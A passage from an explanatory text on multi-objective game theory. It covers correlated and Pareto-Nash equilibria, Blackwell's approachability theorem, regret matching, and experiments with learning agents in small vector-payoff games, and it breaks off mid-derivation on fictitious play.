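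Changing the probabilities fixes the example. Suppose the mediator recommends (L, M) with probability $x$ and (R, M) otherwise. The row player's average score is $2x - 1$, and M is the column player's best single action for any $x$ from 1/4 to 3/4. The published example is at the edge of this range, which is why M and R tie. If the column player can mix actions, the best response has an average score of $1 - 2x$, so M is best only at $x = 1/2$. At that value, M gives the column player (2, 2), worth 4, the most this player can get. The row player still gets 10 from L or R. Neither player can gain by deviating, even by mixing, so Rădulescu and colleagues are right that this game has a single-signal equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium.

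The utilities of 10 and 4 are the same as in the equilibrium in beliefs, and they again depend on what each player averages. Suppose a manager sends the workshop partners new recommendations every day. The row partner judges chair days and table days separately, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 3). The column partner receives M every day, so he judges all the days together, with an average of (2, 2). If the manager instead drew one pair of recommendations and kept it, the column partner would get only 3, as in the hierarchical equilibrium.

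The recommendations must also be private. If the column partner saw the row partner's recommendation, the usual cycle of switching would start again, so a public signal such as an electricity price couldn't stabilise this game.

*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) shows that, for ordinary games, correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies a few conditions. One of these, the *sure-thing principle*, separates the two versions. Under this principle, a choice that is best however an uncertain event turns out is also best before the event. A row partner who judges the average over all days violates it. With equal weights, obeying is best after L and after R, but obeying both gives an overall average worth 8, while always playing L gives 10.

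### The game without M

Rădulescu and colleagues also give a single-signal example for the (Im)balancing act without M, in which the mediator recommends each of the four remaining cells with probability 1/4. Whatever recommendation the column player receives, the row player is equally likely to play L or R. The column player therefore gets 3 from either L or R but 4 from an even mixture, so this example also fails if players may mix.

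No other probabilities help in this game. A column player who is told to play L obeys only if the best response gives an average score of 1, which requires the row player to be certain to play R. The column player obeys R only if the row player is certain to play L. The mediator can therefore recommend only (R, L) and (L, R). But the row player then knows what the column player will do and can raise their utility from 8 to 16 by switching actions. When players may mix, this game therefore has no single-signal equilibrium in which the mediator recommends single actions.

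An equilibrium does exist if the mediator may recommend a mixed strategy. Suppose the mediator recommends L or R to the row player with equal probability, and always recommends an even mixture to the column player. The column player now gets 4 and the row player 10, and neither can gain by disobeying. Each of the four cells still occurs a quarter of the time, as in the published example, but the column player no longer judges L and R separately.

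*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) discusses the known result that recommending mixed strategies in an ordinary game produces no new equilibrium distributions, because the mediator can carry out the randomisation and recommend the resulting actions. Under SER, this replacement can fail because a player who likes balance may accept a mixture but reject each action in it when recommended alone.

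### Neither version contains the other

In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues call the multi-signal version more general. The (Im)balancing act shows that a single-signal equilibrium need not be a multi-signal one. The converse can also fail, as it does in their third game, where the only pure Nash equilibrium under SER was for both players to play M.

For that game, they propose that the mediator recommend (L, L) or (M, M) with equal probability. When told to play L, the column player would again gain by mixing L with a little M, so this is not a single-signal equilibrium if players may mix.

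It is a multi-signal equilibrium, however, which Rădulescu and colleagues tested only by experiment. The overall average is the midpoint of (4, 1) and (3, 2), which is (3.5, 1.5). It gives the row player a utility of 14.5 and the column player 5.25. After M, as before, no switch gives either player more of any objective. After L, the only alternatives worth checking are M for the column player and R for the row player, each of which changes (4, 1) to (1, 2). If a player makes this switch with probability $q$, the overall average becomes

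$$(3.5 - 1.5q,\; 1.5 + 0.5q).$$

The column player's utility is then $5.25 - 0.5q - 0.75q^2$, which falls as $q$ rises. The row player's utility is convex, so its maximum is at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, and $q = 1$ gives only 8. The column player wants more balance when it judges the L days alone, but over all days, the M days already provide that balance.

### When checking single actions is enough

In an ordinary game, the gain from switching to a mixed action is the weighted average of the gains from switching to each action in the mixture. If none of those gains is positive, their average cannot be positive either. *Correlated optimin* (2026) uses this fact to show that a correlated equilibrium remains stable when players may respond to a recommendation with a mixed action.

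Under SER, checking single actions is enough if utility is linear in the player's own probabilities. It is also enough if utility is quasiconvex, because mixing then never beats the best single action. That is why the row player passed every test above. For other utility functions, checking single actions isn't enough in general. If utility is strictly quasiconcave and two best actions tie but have different average vectors, some mixture of them is better than both.

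The choice of test also affects a question that Rădulescu and colleagues leave open, whether a single-signal equilibrium always exists. The closest published discussion appears to be about lotteries for money. *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (Phade and Anantharam, 2018) studies players who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model by Tversky and Kahneman in which people may overweight some probabilities and underweight others. It uses Keskin's definition of correlated equilibrium, which also checks only single actions. But Keskin values a mixture of a player's own actions as the average of those actions' values, so mixing never offers an extra gain.

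Keskin's existence argument carries over to vector games. Suppose each player judges every action by the SER it would give against the others' strategies, and values a mixture as the average of these utilities. This value is linear in the player's own probabilities, so if the utility functions are continuous, Nash's proof gives a set of strategies in which every action a player uses is a best single action. A mediator who draws recommendations independently from these strategies has a single-signal equilibrium under the published definition. Such an equilibrium therefore always exists for continuous utility functions if players can depart only to single actions. If they can also depart to mixtures, one may not exist, as the game without M shows.

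A correlated equilibrium is again guaranteed to exist, at least for two players, if the mediator may recommend mixed strategies. The mediator can build its lottery from Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, because each player's belief there is a mixture of the opponent's best responses. The mediator independently draws one of these best responses for each player and recommends it.

Phade and Anantharam also find that restricting the mediator to recommending actions can exclude some outcomes. In ordinary games, other kinds of private message add no new outcomes, a result called the *revelation principle*. They show that this principle fails under cumulative prospect theory. It also fails under SER when players may mix. In the game without M, the mediator could tell the row player to play L or R with equal probability and tell the column player nothing. The column player would then choose the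 even mixture, and both players would get the same utilities as when the mediator recommended it.

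## What can be guaranteed without a utility function

Every equilibrium described so far depends on how each player trades one objective against another, which is often unknown. In the 1950s, the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and David Blackwell found ways to analyse vector games without this information. Shapley looked for strategies from which no player can make an unambiguous improvement by changing strategy alone, and Blackwell asked which average payoffs a player can secure against any opponent.

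### Pareto-Nash equilibrium

One payoff vector *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In a *Pareto-Nash equilibrium*, no player can change strategy alone and get an average payoff vector that dominates the current one, so a player who changes strategy alone to gain on one objective must lose on another.

The idea came out of military planning. Rigby's operations research group had to analyse a combat situation in which moving forces and hindering their movement were critical (Shapley and Rigby, 1959, *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*). An earlier version of the paper, *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (Shapley, 1956), considers two opponents whose payoffs count things like ships, men and money, with unknown relative values. One side wants more of everything, and the other wants the first to have less of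 everything.

For the two commuters, every pair of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a taxi is always faster than the train but more expensive, even when shared, so neither choice dominates the other. If there were also a bus that cost 6 and took 40 units of time, a commuter who ever took it could save both money and time by switching those trips to the train, which costs 5 and takes 30. We can therefore rule out the bus from every Pareto-Nash equilibrium, knowing only that the commuters dislike cost and delay.

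A Pareto-Nash equilibrium exists in every finite vector game. To prove this, choose any strictly positive weights $w_{i,o}$ for each player $i$ and objective $o$, and use them to turn the payoffs into single numbers. By Nash's theorem the resulting scalar game has an equilibrium $s^*$. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be player $i$'s average vector at $s^*$, and suppose the player could switch to a strategy whose average vector $\mathbf{y}$ dominates $\mathbf{x}$. Every term of the sum below is then zero or positive, and at least one is positive, so

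$$\sum_o w_{i,o}\,(y_o - x_o) > 0.$$

The switch would raise the player's weighted sum, which is impossible because $s^*$ is an equilibrium of the scalar game. So no such switch exists, and $s^*$ is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The weights don't have to match any player's real preferences.

The proof needs strictly positive weights. A player who puts weight 0 on the second objective is indifferent between (3, 1) and (3, 2), so an equilibrium of the scalar game may leave that player with (3, 1) when (3, 2) is available. Shapley's looser definition, the *weak* equilibrium point, allows this because it requires only that no player can improve every objective at once, and switching from (3, 1) to (3, 2) improves only the second. His *strong* equilibrium points are the Pareto-Nash equilibria defined above.

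### Finding the weights behind an equilibrium

Shapley also proved the converse, that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium of a finite game is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the scalar game for some strictly positive weights. For weak equilibrium points, some of the weights may be zero.

When the other players' strategies are fixed and a player has two objectives, the average vectors open to that player fill a polygon. An undominated vector lies on the polygon's upper right edge, so some line touches the polygon there and leaves the rest of it below and to the left. The slope of that line gives the weights. Shapley points out that this argument relies on the polygon's straight sides. If the available vectors filled a disc of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) would be undominated, but the only line that touches the disc there is vertical, which puts weight 0 on the second objective.

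With the commuters we can work the weights out. If Y takes the taxi with probability $y$, X is willing to mix taxi and train only when X's weight on cost is

$$w_X = \frac{4}{7 - 2y}.$$

Two commuters who each toss a coin every morning therefore behave as if cost had a weight of 2/3. If Y always takes the taxi and X still randomizes, X must give cost a weight of 4/5.

The two players may need different weights. This matters even if their payoffs are exactly opposed on each objective, as in Shapley's combat games. Suppose one outcome gives X a ship at Y's expense and gives Y money at X's expense. If X cares mainly about ships and Y mainly about money, both prefer this exchange to no exchange. The scalar game is no longer zero-sum, although the vector game was. Shapley also extends his theorem to games whose vector payoffs aren't opposed, but finds the argument for this kind of solution less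 compelling there.

Non-linear utility under SER can remove equilibria, as it does in the (Im)balancing act, but the theorem implies that it can't create one that no weighted sum would support, as long as players always want more of each objective. At a Nash equilibrium for such players, nobody can switch to a dominating average, so the profile is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, and some set of weights therefore supports it. For example, the athlete in the shared gym splits sessions evenly because of a taste for balance, but an athlete with weights of 1/2 and 1/2 would be willing to do the same.

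Under ESR, a Nash equilibrium may not be a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The player who preferred (0.4, 0.4) to (0, 1) and (1, 0) can choose it in a Nash equilibrium, but never in a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because an even mixture of the other two averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates it. A list of Pareto-Nash equilibria can therefore omit what people who play only once will actually do.

Rădulescu and colleagues credit Borm and colleagues with proving in 1990 that Pareto-Nash equilibria exist in two-player games, and Voorneveld and colleagues with characterising them further in 1999. They also describe a 2005 algorithm by Lozovanu and colleagues, which goes through the possible weights and finds the Nash equilibria of the scalar game that each produces. There are infinitely many weights, so trying them one at a time covers only a sample.

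### The price is prediction

In the (Im)balancing act, the two workshop partners always work a total of four hours a day. Every average vector therefore sums to 4, so more time on chairs means less on tables and no vector dominates another. This makes every profile a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. But given the partners' utility functions, no profile is stable under SER. The existence theorem holds in this game, but we can't use it to predict what the partners will do.

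Even a little information about weights would shrink this set. Assuming both partners have linear utility, every profile is worth the same to them if they weigh chairs and tables equally. A partner who puts slightly more weight on chairs always plays L, and one who puts slightly more on tables always plays R. So if neither partner weighs the two products equally, the only possible equilibria are the four profiles in which each partner always plays L or always plays R.

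How serious the loss is depends on why the trade-offs are missing. If the players have trade-offs that the analyst doesn't know, the Pareto-Nash equilibria are only candidates for a stable outcome, and in the workshop every candidate is wrong. Alternatively, the players themselves may have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that they can't rank some pairs of outcomes. A player who can't compare (3, 1) with (2, 2) has no reason to switch from one to the other, so the profile is stable in a real sense. But it may be stable only because the players are undecided, and a partner who later forms a preference may well switch.

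*Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (Bade, 2005) generalises Shapley's result. A preference is *complete* if it ranks every pair of outcomes, and an incomplete preference can be completed in many ways by filling in the missing comparisons. Bade shows that the set of Nash equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences is the union of the equilibrium sets of certain games in which those preferences have been completed. If a vector of concave functions can represent the incomplete preferences, weighted sums of those functions are enough to produce these games.

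Bade's examples are firms in markets with few sellers, where ordinary models sometimes have no equilibrium. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, giving these firms several criteria leads to new solutions to that problem. But the reviewer adds that these games have very many equilibria, because preferred deviations are harder to find. Game theorists usually narrow down the equilibria by adding requirements, such as robustness to small mistakes. Following Bade's own hints, the reviewer considers this approach less promising here than one would hope.

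Incomplete preferences are perhaps easiest to accept in organisations. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* extends Shapley's equilibrium to general games and relates it to an equilibrium in which each player runs a bargaining game among internal factions. Suppose each faction cares about one objective and can veto any change that hurts it. The organisation then changes strategy only if no faction loses, as in a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Outsiders would see it rarely change strategy, and this inertia would come from its decision rules.

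Weighted sums are no longer enough if players can't mix. A mine owner might have to pick a single site from (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the other sites dominates (4, 4), yet no weights select it. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) extends Shapley's characterisation to such non-convex cases by using other functions to turn vectors into numbers, and applies the method to two competing firms with two criteria each. It also points to weaknesses of mixed strategies in vector games. Characterising equilibria does not guarantee that one exists. Scalar matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so a vector game can also lack a Pareto-Nash equilibrium when players can't mix.

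A large set of equilibria can still be worth finding. Rigby argues in his note that the work may be extremely tedious, but that the result limits the range over which anyone has to compare weights. A commander who can't put a price on a ship may be able to say whether it is worth more or less than a given sum, and that may be enough to choose between the remaining equilibria.

### Minimax and the order of moves

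In a two-player game, one player may care less about what is stable than about what is safe. For scalar payoffs, von Neumann's minimax theorem answers this. Let $f(x, y)$ be the average payoff to player X when X uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the opponent uses $y$. In a finite game,

$$\max_x \min_y f(x,y) = \min_y \max_x f(x,y).$$

X chooses first on the left side, and the opponent chooses first on the right. Since the two sides are equal, X loses nothing by going first.

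We can put the same theorem in terms of a goal. Suppose X wants an average payoff of at least $c$. If X has a reply that achieves this against each strategy of the opponent, then X also has a single strategy that achieves it against all of them. Nash's theorem gives a quick proof. Let the opponent's payoff be the negative of X's, and let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium in which X gets $v$. X can't get more than $v$ against $y^*$, but some reply to $y^*$ earns X at least $c$, so $c \le v$. The opponent can't push X below $v$ when X plays $x^*$, so $x^*$ earns X at least $c$ against every strategy.

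With vector payoffs, "at least $c$" has no clear meaning. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) replaces it with a *target set*, a collection of average payoff vectors the player would accept. Specifying a target set requires much less than specifying a utility function. For example, a commuter can aim to stay within a monthly budget and arrive on time three days out of four without putting a price on punctuality.

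With vector payoffs, the exchange of order fails. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example. X chooses a number $p$ and the opponent chooses a number $q$, both from 0 to 1, and the payoff is the vector $(p, q)$. X's target is the diagonal, $p = q$. If X sees $q$ first, it can reach the target by choosing $p = q$, but no single $p$ works for every $q$. X's safest choice is $p = 1/2$, which still lets the opponent choose $q = 0$ or $q = 1$ and leave the payoff about 0.35 away from the diagonal.

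X can easily secure either half of the goal separately. Setting $p = 1$ guarantees that $p$ is at least $q$, and setting $p = 0$ guarantees that $p$ is at most $q$. Each condition involves only one number, $p - q$, so the minimax theorem covers it. But the two conditions call for different strategies, and X has to meet both in a single play.

### Steering the average

If the game is repeated, X can attend to one condition at a time. In the diagonal game, X only needs to start with any choice and then copy the opponent's previous one. Every $q$ except the latest then has a matching $p$, so after $n$ rounds the averages of $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $1/n$.

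Blackwell's approachability theorem makes this general. A target set is *approachable* if the player has a strategy that brings the average payoff as close to it as desired and keeps it there, with a deadline that doesn't depend on what the opponent does. It is *excludable* if the opponent can, in the same sense, keep the average at least some fixed distance away. For a finite game and a closed convex target, the theorem states that

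- the target is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose average payoff lies in the target,
- a target that isn't approachable is excludable.

One direction is easy. If the opponent has a strategy to which the player has no good reply, the opponent just repeats it, and the average stays away from the target. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, describes the steering strategy that proves the other direction. Whenever the average $\bar{\mathbf{g}}_n$ after $n$ rounds is outside the target, the player

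1. finds the nearest point $\boldsymbol{\pi}_n$ in the target,
2. draws the line through $\boldsymbol{\pi}_n$ at right angles to the direction of $\bar{\mathbf{g}}_n$ (with more than two objectives, a plane or its equivalent),
3. plays a mixed strategy whose expected payoff is on the line or beyond it, whatever the opponent does.

Because the target is convex, all of it lies on the line or beyond it. For every strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff in the target, and therefore on the correct side of the line. Which side the payoff falls on depends on a single number, a weighted sum of its components, so the minimax theorem gives the player one strategy that works against every strategy of the opponent. This reduces the vector problem to a series of scalar problems, with new weights in every round.

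To see how fast this works, let $d_n$ be the distance from the average to the target after $n$ rounds, and let $\mathbf{g}_{n+1}$ be the next payoff. Then

$$(n+1)^2 d_{n+1}^2 \leq n^2 d_n^2 + \|\mathbf{g}_{n+1} - \boldsymbol{\pi}_n\|^2 + 2n\,(\bar{\mathbf{g}}_n - \boldsymbol{\pi}_n)\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{n+1} - \boldsymbol{\pi}_n).$$

Step 3 makes the last term zero or negative on average. The middle term is at most some constant $K$, so $n^2 d_n^2$ grows by at most $K$ per round on average, and the expected distance after $n$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{K/n}$. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. In general, no strategy can improve on this rate, since even the average of repeated fair coin tosses converges to its mean no faster.

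To use the strategy, the player needs to know only the current average and the number of rounds so far, and nothing about the opponent's aims. Determining in advance whether a target is approachable can be hard (Perchet notes that the question is NP-hard even for a single-point target), but the player can use the strategy without knowing the answer. If the target is not approachable, the average still gets as close to it as the player could guarantee by knowing the opponent's mixed strategy and replying to it.

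How much a player remembers matters more. Perchet reports a result by Lehrer and Solan that a player who remembers only the last $M$ rounds can still get within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{M}$ of an approachable convex target, by steering for $M$ rounds, forgetting everything and starting again. Steering by the average of the last $M$ rounds is riskier. In an example by Zapechelnyuk, the opponent can make this moving average cycle forever, repeatedly returning to a distance of about 1/2 from the target.

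### The workshop again

The column partner in the (Im)balancing act wants an even split between chairs and tables, which is the vector (2, 2). This target is approachable because it is convex and the column partner has a reply that achieves it against any habit of the row partner. With L again scored as 1, M as 0 and R as −1, the column partner can keep a running total of both partners' scores and play R when the total is positive, L when it is negative and M when it is zero. The total then stays between −1 and 1, whatever the row partner does. After 30 days the average is within 1/30 of an hour, or two minutes, of an even split.

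This gives the game an equilibrium if strategies may depend on past play and both partners judge the average over an unlimited run. The game has none when each partner picks one mixed strategy and repeats it. If the column partner steers, the average tends to (2, 2), which gives the column partner a utility of 4, the highest possible. The row partner gets 8 and can't change that, so neither can gain by changing strategy. In the original game, whoever announced a mixed strategy first was at a disadvantage. Here the column partner gets the benefit of replying without any announcement, by correcting the previous day's imbalance.

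The row partner has no such strategy. Against any fixed habit of the column partner, the row partner can get at least 10 by bringing the average to at least three hours on one of the two products. The vectors worth at least 10 form two separate regions, one heavy in chairs and one heavy in tables. Because the two regions together are not convex, having a good reply to every habit does not guarantee 10, and the column partner can keep the average out of both regions permanently.

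This difference corresponds to the one between quasiconcave and quasiconvex utility. If a player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, the average payoff vectors worth at least a given amount form a convex set. Under SER, such a player can secure in the long run the utility of a best reply to the least favourable opposing mixed strategy. A player who dislikes mixtures has no general guarantee of this kind.

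### Targets that can be neither approached nor excluded

With a non-convex target, it's also possible that the player can't guarantee reaching the target and the opponent can't guarantee preventing it. In this game, the player chooses to rest or work, and the opponent chooses left or right.

| | Opponent chooses left | Opponent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player rests** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Player works** | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

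In one piece of the target, the first average is exactly 1/2 and the second is at most 1/4. In the other, the first is exactly 1 and the second is at least 1/4.

Suppose the player knows the game will last 100 rounds. The player works for the first 50 and counts how often the opponent chooses right. If the count is 25 or less, the player rests for the remaining 50, so the first average is 1/2 and the second is at most 1/4. If the count is more than 25, the player keeps working, so the first average is 1 and the second is above 1/4. The player reaches the target either way. The same plan works for any even number of rounds, so the opponent can't exclude the target.

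But the player can't stay near the target indefinitely. Late in the game the averages move very slowly, so moving from one piece to the other would mean spending many rounds in the gap between them. The player has to settle near one piece, and the opponent can see which. If the first average stays near 1/2, the opponent always chooses right, and the second average rises towards 1/2. If the first average stays near 1, the opponent always chooses left, and the second average falls towards 0. The player misses the target in both cases, so the target isn't approachable.

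The outcome depends on whether the player knows when the game will end. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (2016) recounts that the failure for non-convex sets led Blackwell to define weak approachability, in which the strategy may depend on the number of rounds. In *Weak Approachability*, Vieille proved that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. The resting and working game is an example of weak approachability, since the player's plan depends only on the length of the game.

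Even when the target is convex, a player can steer the average payoff to it only if they can see which way the average has drifted and have time to correct it. In a quitting game, players have actions that can end the game, after which nobody can correct the average. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* shows that some convex sets in these games are neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable. Perchet (2011), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, finds the same when players don't fully observe what happened. In Perchet's example, the player can approach every half-space that contains the target but not the target itself.

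### Regret, forecasts and several targets

Blackwell saw in 1956 that approachability also solves a problem about scalar payoffs. A player's *regret* for an action is how much higher the player's average payoff would have been if the player had always chosen that action. The regrets form a vector with one entry per action, and the target is the set of all vectors with no positive entry. A player who knew the opponent's mixed strategy could play a best response and have no positive regret on average. The target is also convex, so by the theorem the player can approach it without knowing anything about the opponent.

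A player can steer towards this target with *regret matching*, a simple rule that a Columbia University lecture note derives from Blackwell's construction. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with regrets of 0.2 for rock, 0.1 for paper and −0.3 for scissors would next play rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3.

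Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems with linear costs, any algorithm with vanishing regret can be converted into one that approaches convex targets, and vice versa. One result is a faster method for *calibrated* forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, earlier methods needed a running time that grew as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, while the new method's running time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The forecaster has to randomise, because no deterministic method is calibrated against every possible sequence of weather, a result for which Perchet cites proofs by Oakes and Dawid.

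*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the theory to a player who must approach several convex sets at once. It applies the method to omniprediction, where one set of forecasts must serve many users who each penalise errors differently.

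## Learning agents and games with many steps

Blackwell's steering strategy specifies a player's move in every round. Most learning methods instead move each agent gradually towards whatever has worked best so far, but a vector game under SER may have no equilibrium for the agents to reach. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tested several of these methods on small vector games. The learners were simple by today's standards, so the results are outdated as evidence of what learning systems can do, but they are still useful examples of what happens when agents keep adapting to each other and no outcome is stable.

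### Learning with and without recommendations

In their 2020 article, Rădulescu and colleagues had two learning agents play the (Im)balancing act, the same game without M, and the third game, in which both playing M is an equilibrium. The agents played each game 10,000 times in a row, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. As before, the row player's utility was the sum of squares and the column player's was the product.

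Each agent kept an estimate $\mathbf{Q}(a)$ of the average vector it got from each action $a$. After playing $a$ and receiving the payoff $\mathbf{p}$, it moved the estimate 5% of the way towards that payoff:

$$\mathbf{Q}(a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(a) + 0.05\,[\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{Q}(a)].$$

The agent then computed the mixed strategy with the highest estimated SER and drew its next action from that strategy. To keep exploring, it sometimes picked an action at random instead, with a probability that started at 10% and shrank by 0.1% of its value after every play.

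In some runs, a mediator recommended actions using the lotteries described earlier. The agents followed the recommendations for the first 500 plays and then chose freely, using separate estimates for each recommendation. They judged the recommendations either one at a time (single-signal) or all together (multi-signal).

| | No recommendations | Single-signal | Multi-signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(Im)balancing act** | No convergence; mostly (R, L), (L, R) and (M, M) | Return to the recommended lottery | Column player drifts from M to R |
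| **Without M** | No convergence; (L, R) and (R, L) more common | Each cell about a quarter of the time | No convergence |
| **Third game** | (L, L), (M, M) or (R, R) about 95% of the time | Follow the recommendations | Follow the recommendations |

The failures to converge agree with the proofs, but the single-signal successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In the (Im)balancing act, a column player who is told to play M can gain 0.25 by mixing M and R. The agents could mix, yet the column player ended up playing M almost every time, possibly because the agents explored so little. At the rate exploration shrank, an agent would make only about 100 random choices after the first 500 plays, about 33 for each action. If the estimates started at zero, the estimate for R would still be about 18% too low after 33 tries, and mixing in some R would usually look unprofitable.

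In the game without M, the recommendations put probability 1/4 on each cell. A column player who ignored them and always mixed L and R evenly would produce the same frequencies and get a utility of 4 instead of 3. We therefore can't tell from the reported frequencies whether the column player followed the recommendations.

In the third game, only (M, M) is an exact equilibrium under SER. The column player could gain only about 0.08 by switching actions at (L, L) and 0.125 at (R, R), so the agents often settled on outcomes that were nearly stable. Rădulescu and colleagues report average utilities of 14.99 for the row player and 5 for the column player with recommendations, compared with 13.98 and 4.38 without them. But the averages without recommendations combine runs that ended in different outcomes. If both players always chose M, they would get 13 and 6, so the column player would prefer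 this to following the recommendations. The averages with recommendations are calculated from the utilities after each recommendation. If the players instead judged the overall average vector, as in the multi-signal version, the row player would value it at 14.5 and the column player at 5.25.

### Predicting how the other player will learn

An agent that learns against another learner faces a moving target. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, tested whether it helps to model the other player. Their basic agent adjusts the probabilities $\pi(a)$ of its actions in small steps, each in the direction that most increases its estimated SER,

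$$u\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbf{Q}(a)\Big).$$

A second kind of agent also estimates the opponent's strategy from how often the opponent chose each action over 100 plays. A third kind predicts how that strategy is about to change, then chooses its own step as if the change had already happened. It doesn't know the opponent's utility function, so it makes the prediction by fitting a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the opponent's last 50 changes of strategy and extrapolating.

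The researchers ran each of five games 30 times, with 3,000 plays per run. When only one agent modelled the opponent's current strategy, play shifted towards the outcome that agent preferred. Predicting the opponent's next change usually added little, and looking several changes ahead had no consistent effect.

In the (Im)balancing act, the basic agents usually ended with one playing L and the other R, which gives the balanced vector (2, 2) that the column player wants. With a different learning algorithm that also predicted the opponent's changes, the row player mixed L and R about evenly while the column player chose M. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this as an approximate correlated equilibrium that the agents found without a mediator.

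That description makes the outcome sound better than it is under SER. Without a mediator, the row player has no recommendations to separate the L days from the R days, and those days judged together are worth less than always playing L. These mixed strategies are an equilibrium under ESR but not under SER. Prediction alone doesn't explain the result, because agents that made similar predictions but learned by the first method still ended with one playing L and the other R.

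### Taking turns to commit

*Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that took turns as leader and follower, with the leader announcing its intentions. In the cooperative version, the leader drew an action from its current strategy and announced it, and the follower adjusted its strategy before playing. Each agent had to use the same strategy in both roles, so a strategy that exploited the opponent when following could be exploited when leading. In the self-interested version, agents could learn one strategy for leading and a separate response to each announcement.

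They ran each of five games 100 times, with 5,000 plays per run. They also changed some payoffs in the third game so that (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) became exact equilibria. For instance, they changed the vector for row L and column M from (1, 2) to (1, 1.5), which removed the column player's gain from mixing a little M into L.

Agents that couldn't communicate usually reached an equilibrium if the game had one, but not always the one that both would have chosen with better information. A two-action version of the third game has equilibria at (L, L), worth 17 and 4, and (M, M), worth 13 and 6. The agents mostly reached (M, M). Early on, the column player chose L and M about equally often, so L gave the row player an average of (2.5, 1.25) and M gave (3, 1.5). M was better on both objectives, and by the time the row player could learn the value of (L, L), the column player had also moved towards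 M.

In the (Im)balancing act, the average utility over 100 runs levelled off even though the agents in each run kept cycling. A flat learning curve is therefore poor evidence of an equilibrium. Cooperative announcements reduced the early swings and made learning moderately faster in games with equilibria, but in games with no equilibrium the outcomes were much the same as without announcements.

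Röpke and colleagues also let agents learn whether to communicate. In longer runs of the games without an equilibrium, where agents could make self-interested announcements, the row player chose to communicate about 80% of the time and the column player about 20%. The column player could already secure the balanced vector (2, 2) without communicating, so an announcement only gave the row player a chance to exploit it.

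### Cyclic equilibria

In games with several equilibria, self-interested agents often learned to alternate between them. Each agent chose its preferred equilibrium when it led, so play switched between (L, L) and (M, M). Röpke and colleagues connect this to a *cyclic equilibrium*, in which the players repeat a fixed sequence of strategies and no player could do better with a different sequence.

Under SER, cycling through actions can be worth much more than repeating any one of them. In one example, both players receive (10, 2) if they both choose A, (2, 10) if they both choose B, and (0, 0) otherwise. Each player's utility is the product of their two average payoffs. If both always play A, each gets a utility of 20. If they alternate between A and B together, the average is (6, 6), for a utility of 36. If each independently tosses a coin every round, they choose different actions half the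 time, and the average falls to (3, 3), for a utility of 9.

The calendar here replaces the mediator, since both players can see from it which action is due. A cyclic equilibrium made up of single actions is therefore also a multi-signal correlated equilibrium. For example, alternating between (L, L) and (M, M) reproduces the lottery that the mediator used in the third game.

However, no fixed cycle is an equilibrium in the (Im)balancing act. The proof that the game has no multi-signal equilibrium used only the players' average scores and departures to a constant action, so it also applies to any fixed cycle. It doesn't apply to the steering strategy described earlier, because that strategy, unlike a fixed cycle, responds to what the row partner has done.

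### Fictitious play

In their 2023 paper, Röpke and colleagues adapt *fictitious play*, an older method for ordinary games, to vector payoffs. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action and treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy. The player then computes a best response and draws an action from it.

Under SER, the best response may be a mixture, so the program has to search all the mixtures for the one with the highest utility. A search that only makes small improvements may stop at a local peak. This might happen, for example, when a player dislikes mixing and could do well at either extreme.

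They converted the two continuous games described earlier to vector games and ran the method 1,000 times on each, with 200 rounds per run. In the game with the polynomial payoff, play came close to the equilibrium after about 100 rounds. In the price game, play settled on one of the two equilibria after about 150 rounds, and chance in the early rounds largely determined which one. Both games have equilibria of the kind the method can find, so these tests don't show what happens when a game has none.

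The (Im)balancing act is simple enough to work out. Let $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ be the average scores of the row and column players so far, with L again scored as 1, M as 0 and R as −1. The row player responds with L if $\hat c$ is positive and R if it is negative, while the column player responds with an average score of $-\hat r$. If we smooth out the rounds and let time $\tau$ grow with the logarithm of their number, the averages follow

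$$\frac{d\hat r}{d\tau} = \operatorname{sign}(\hat c) - \hat r, \qquad \frac{d\hat c}{d\tau} = -\hat r - \hat c.$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\Big(|\hat c| + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat r^2\Big) = -|\hat c| - \hat r^2,$$

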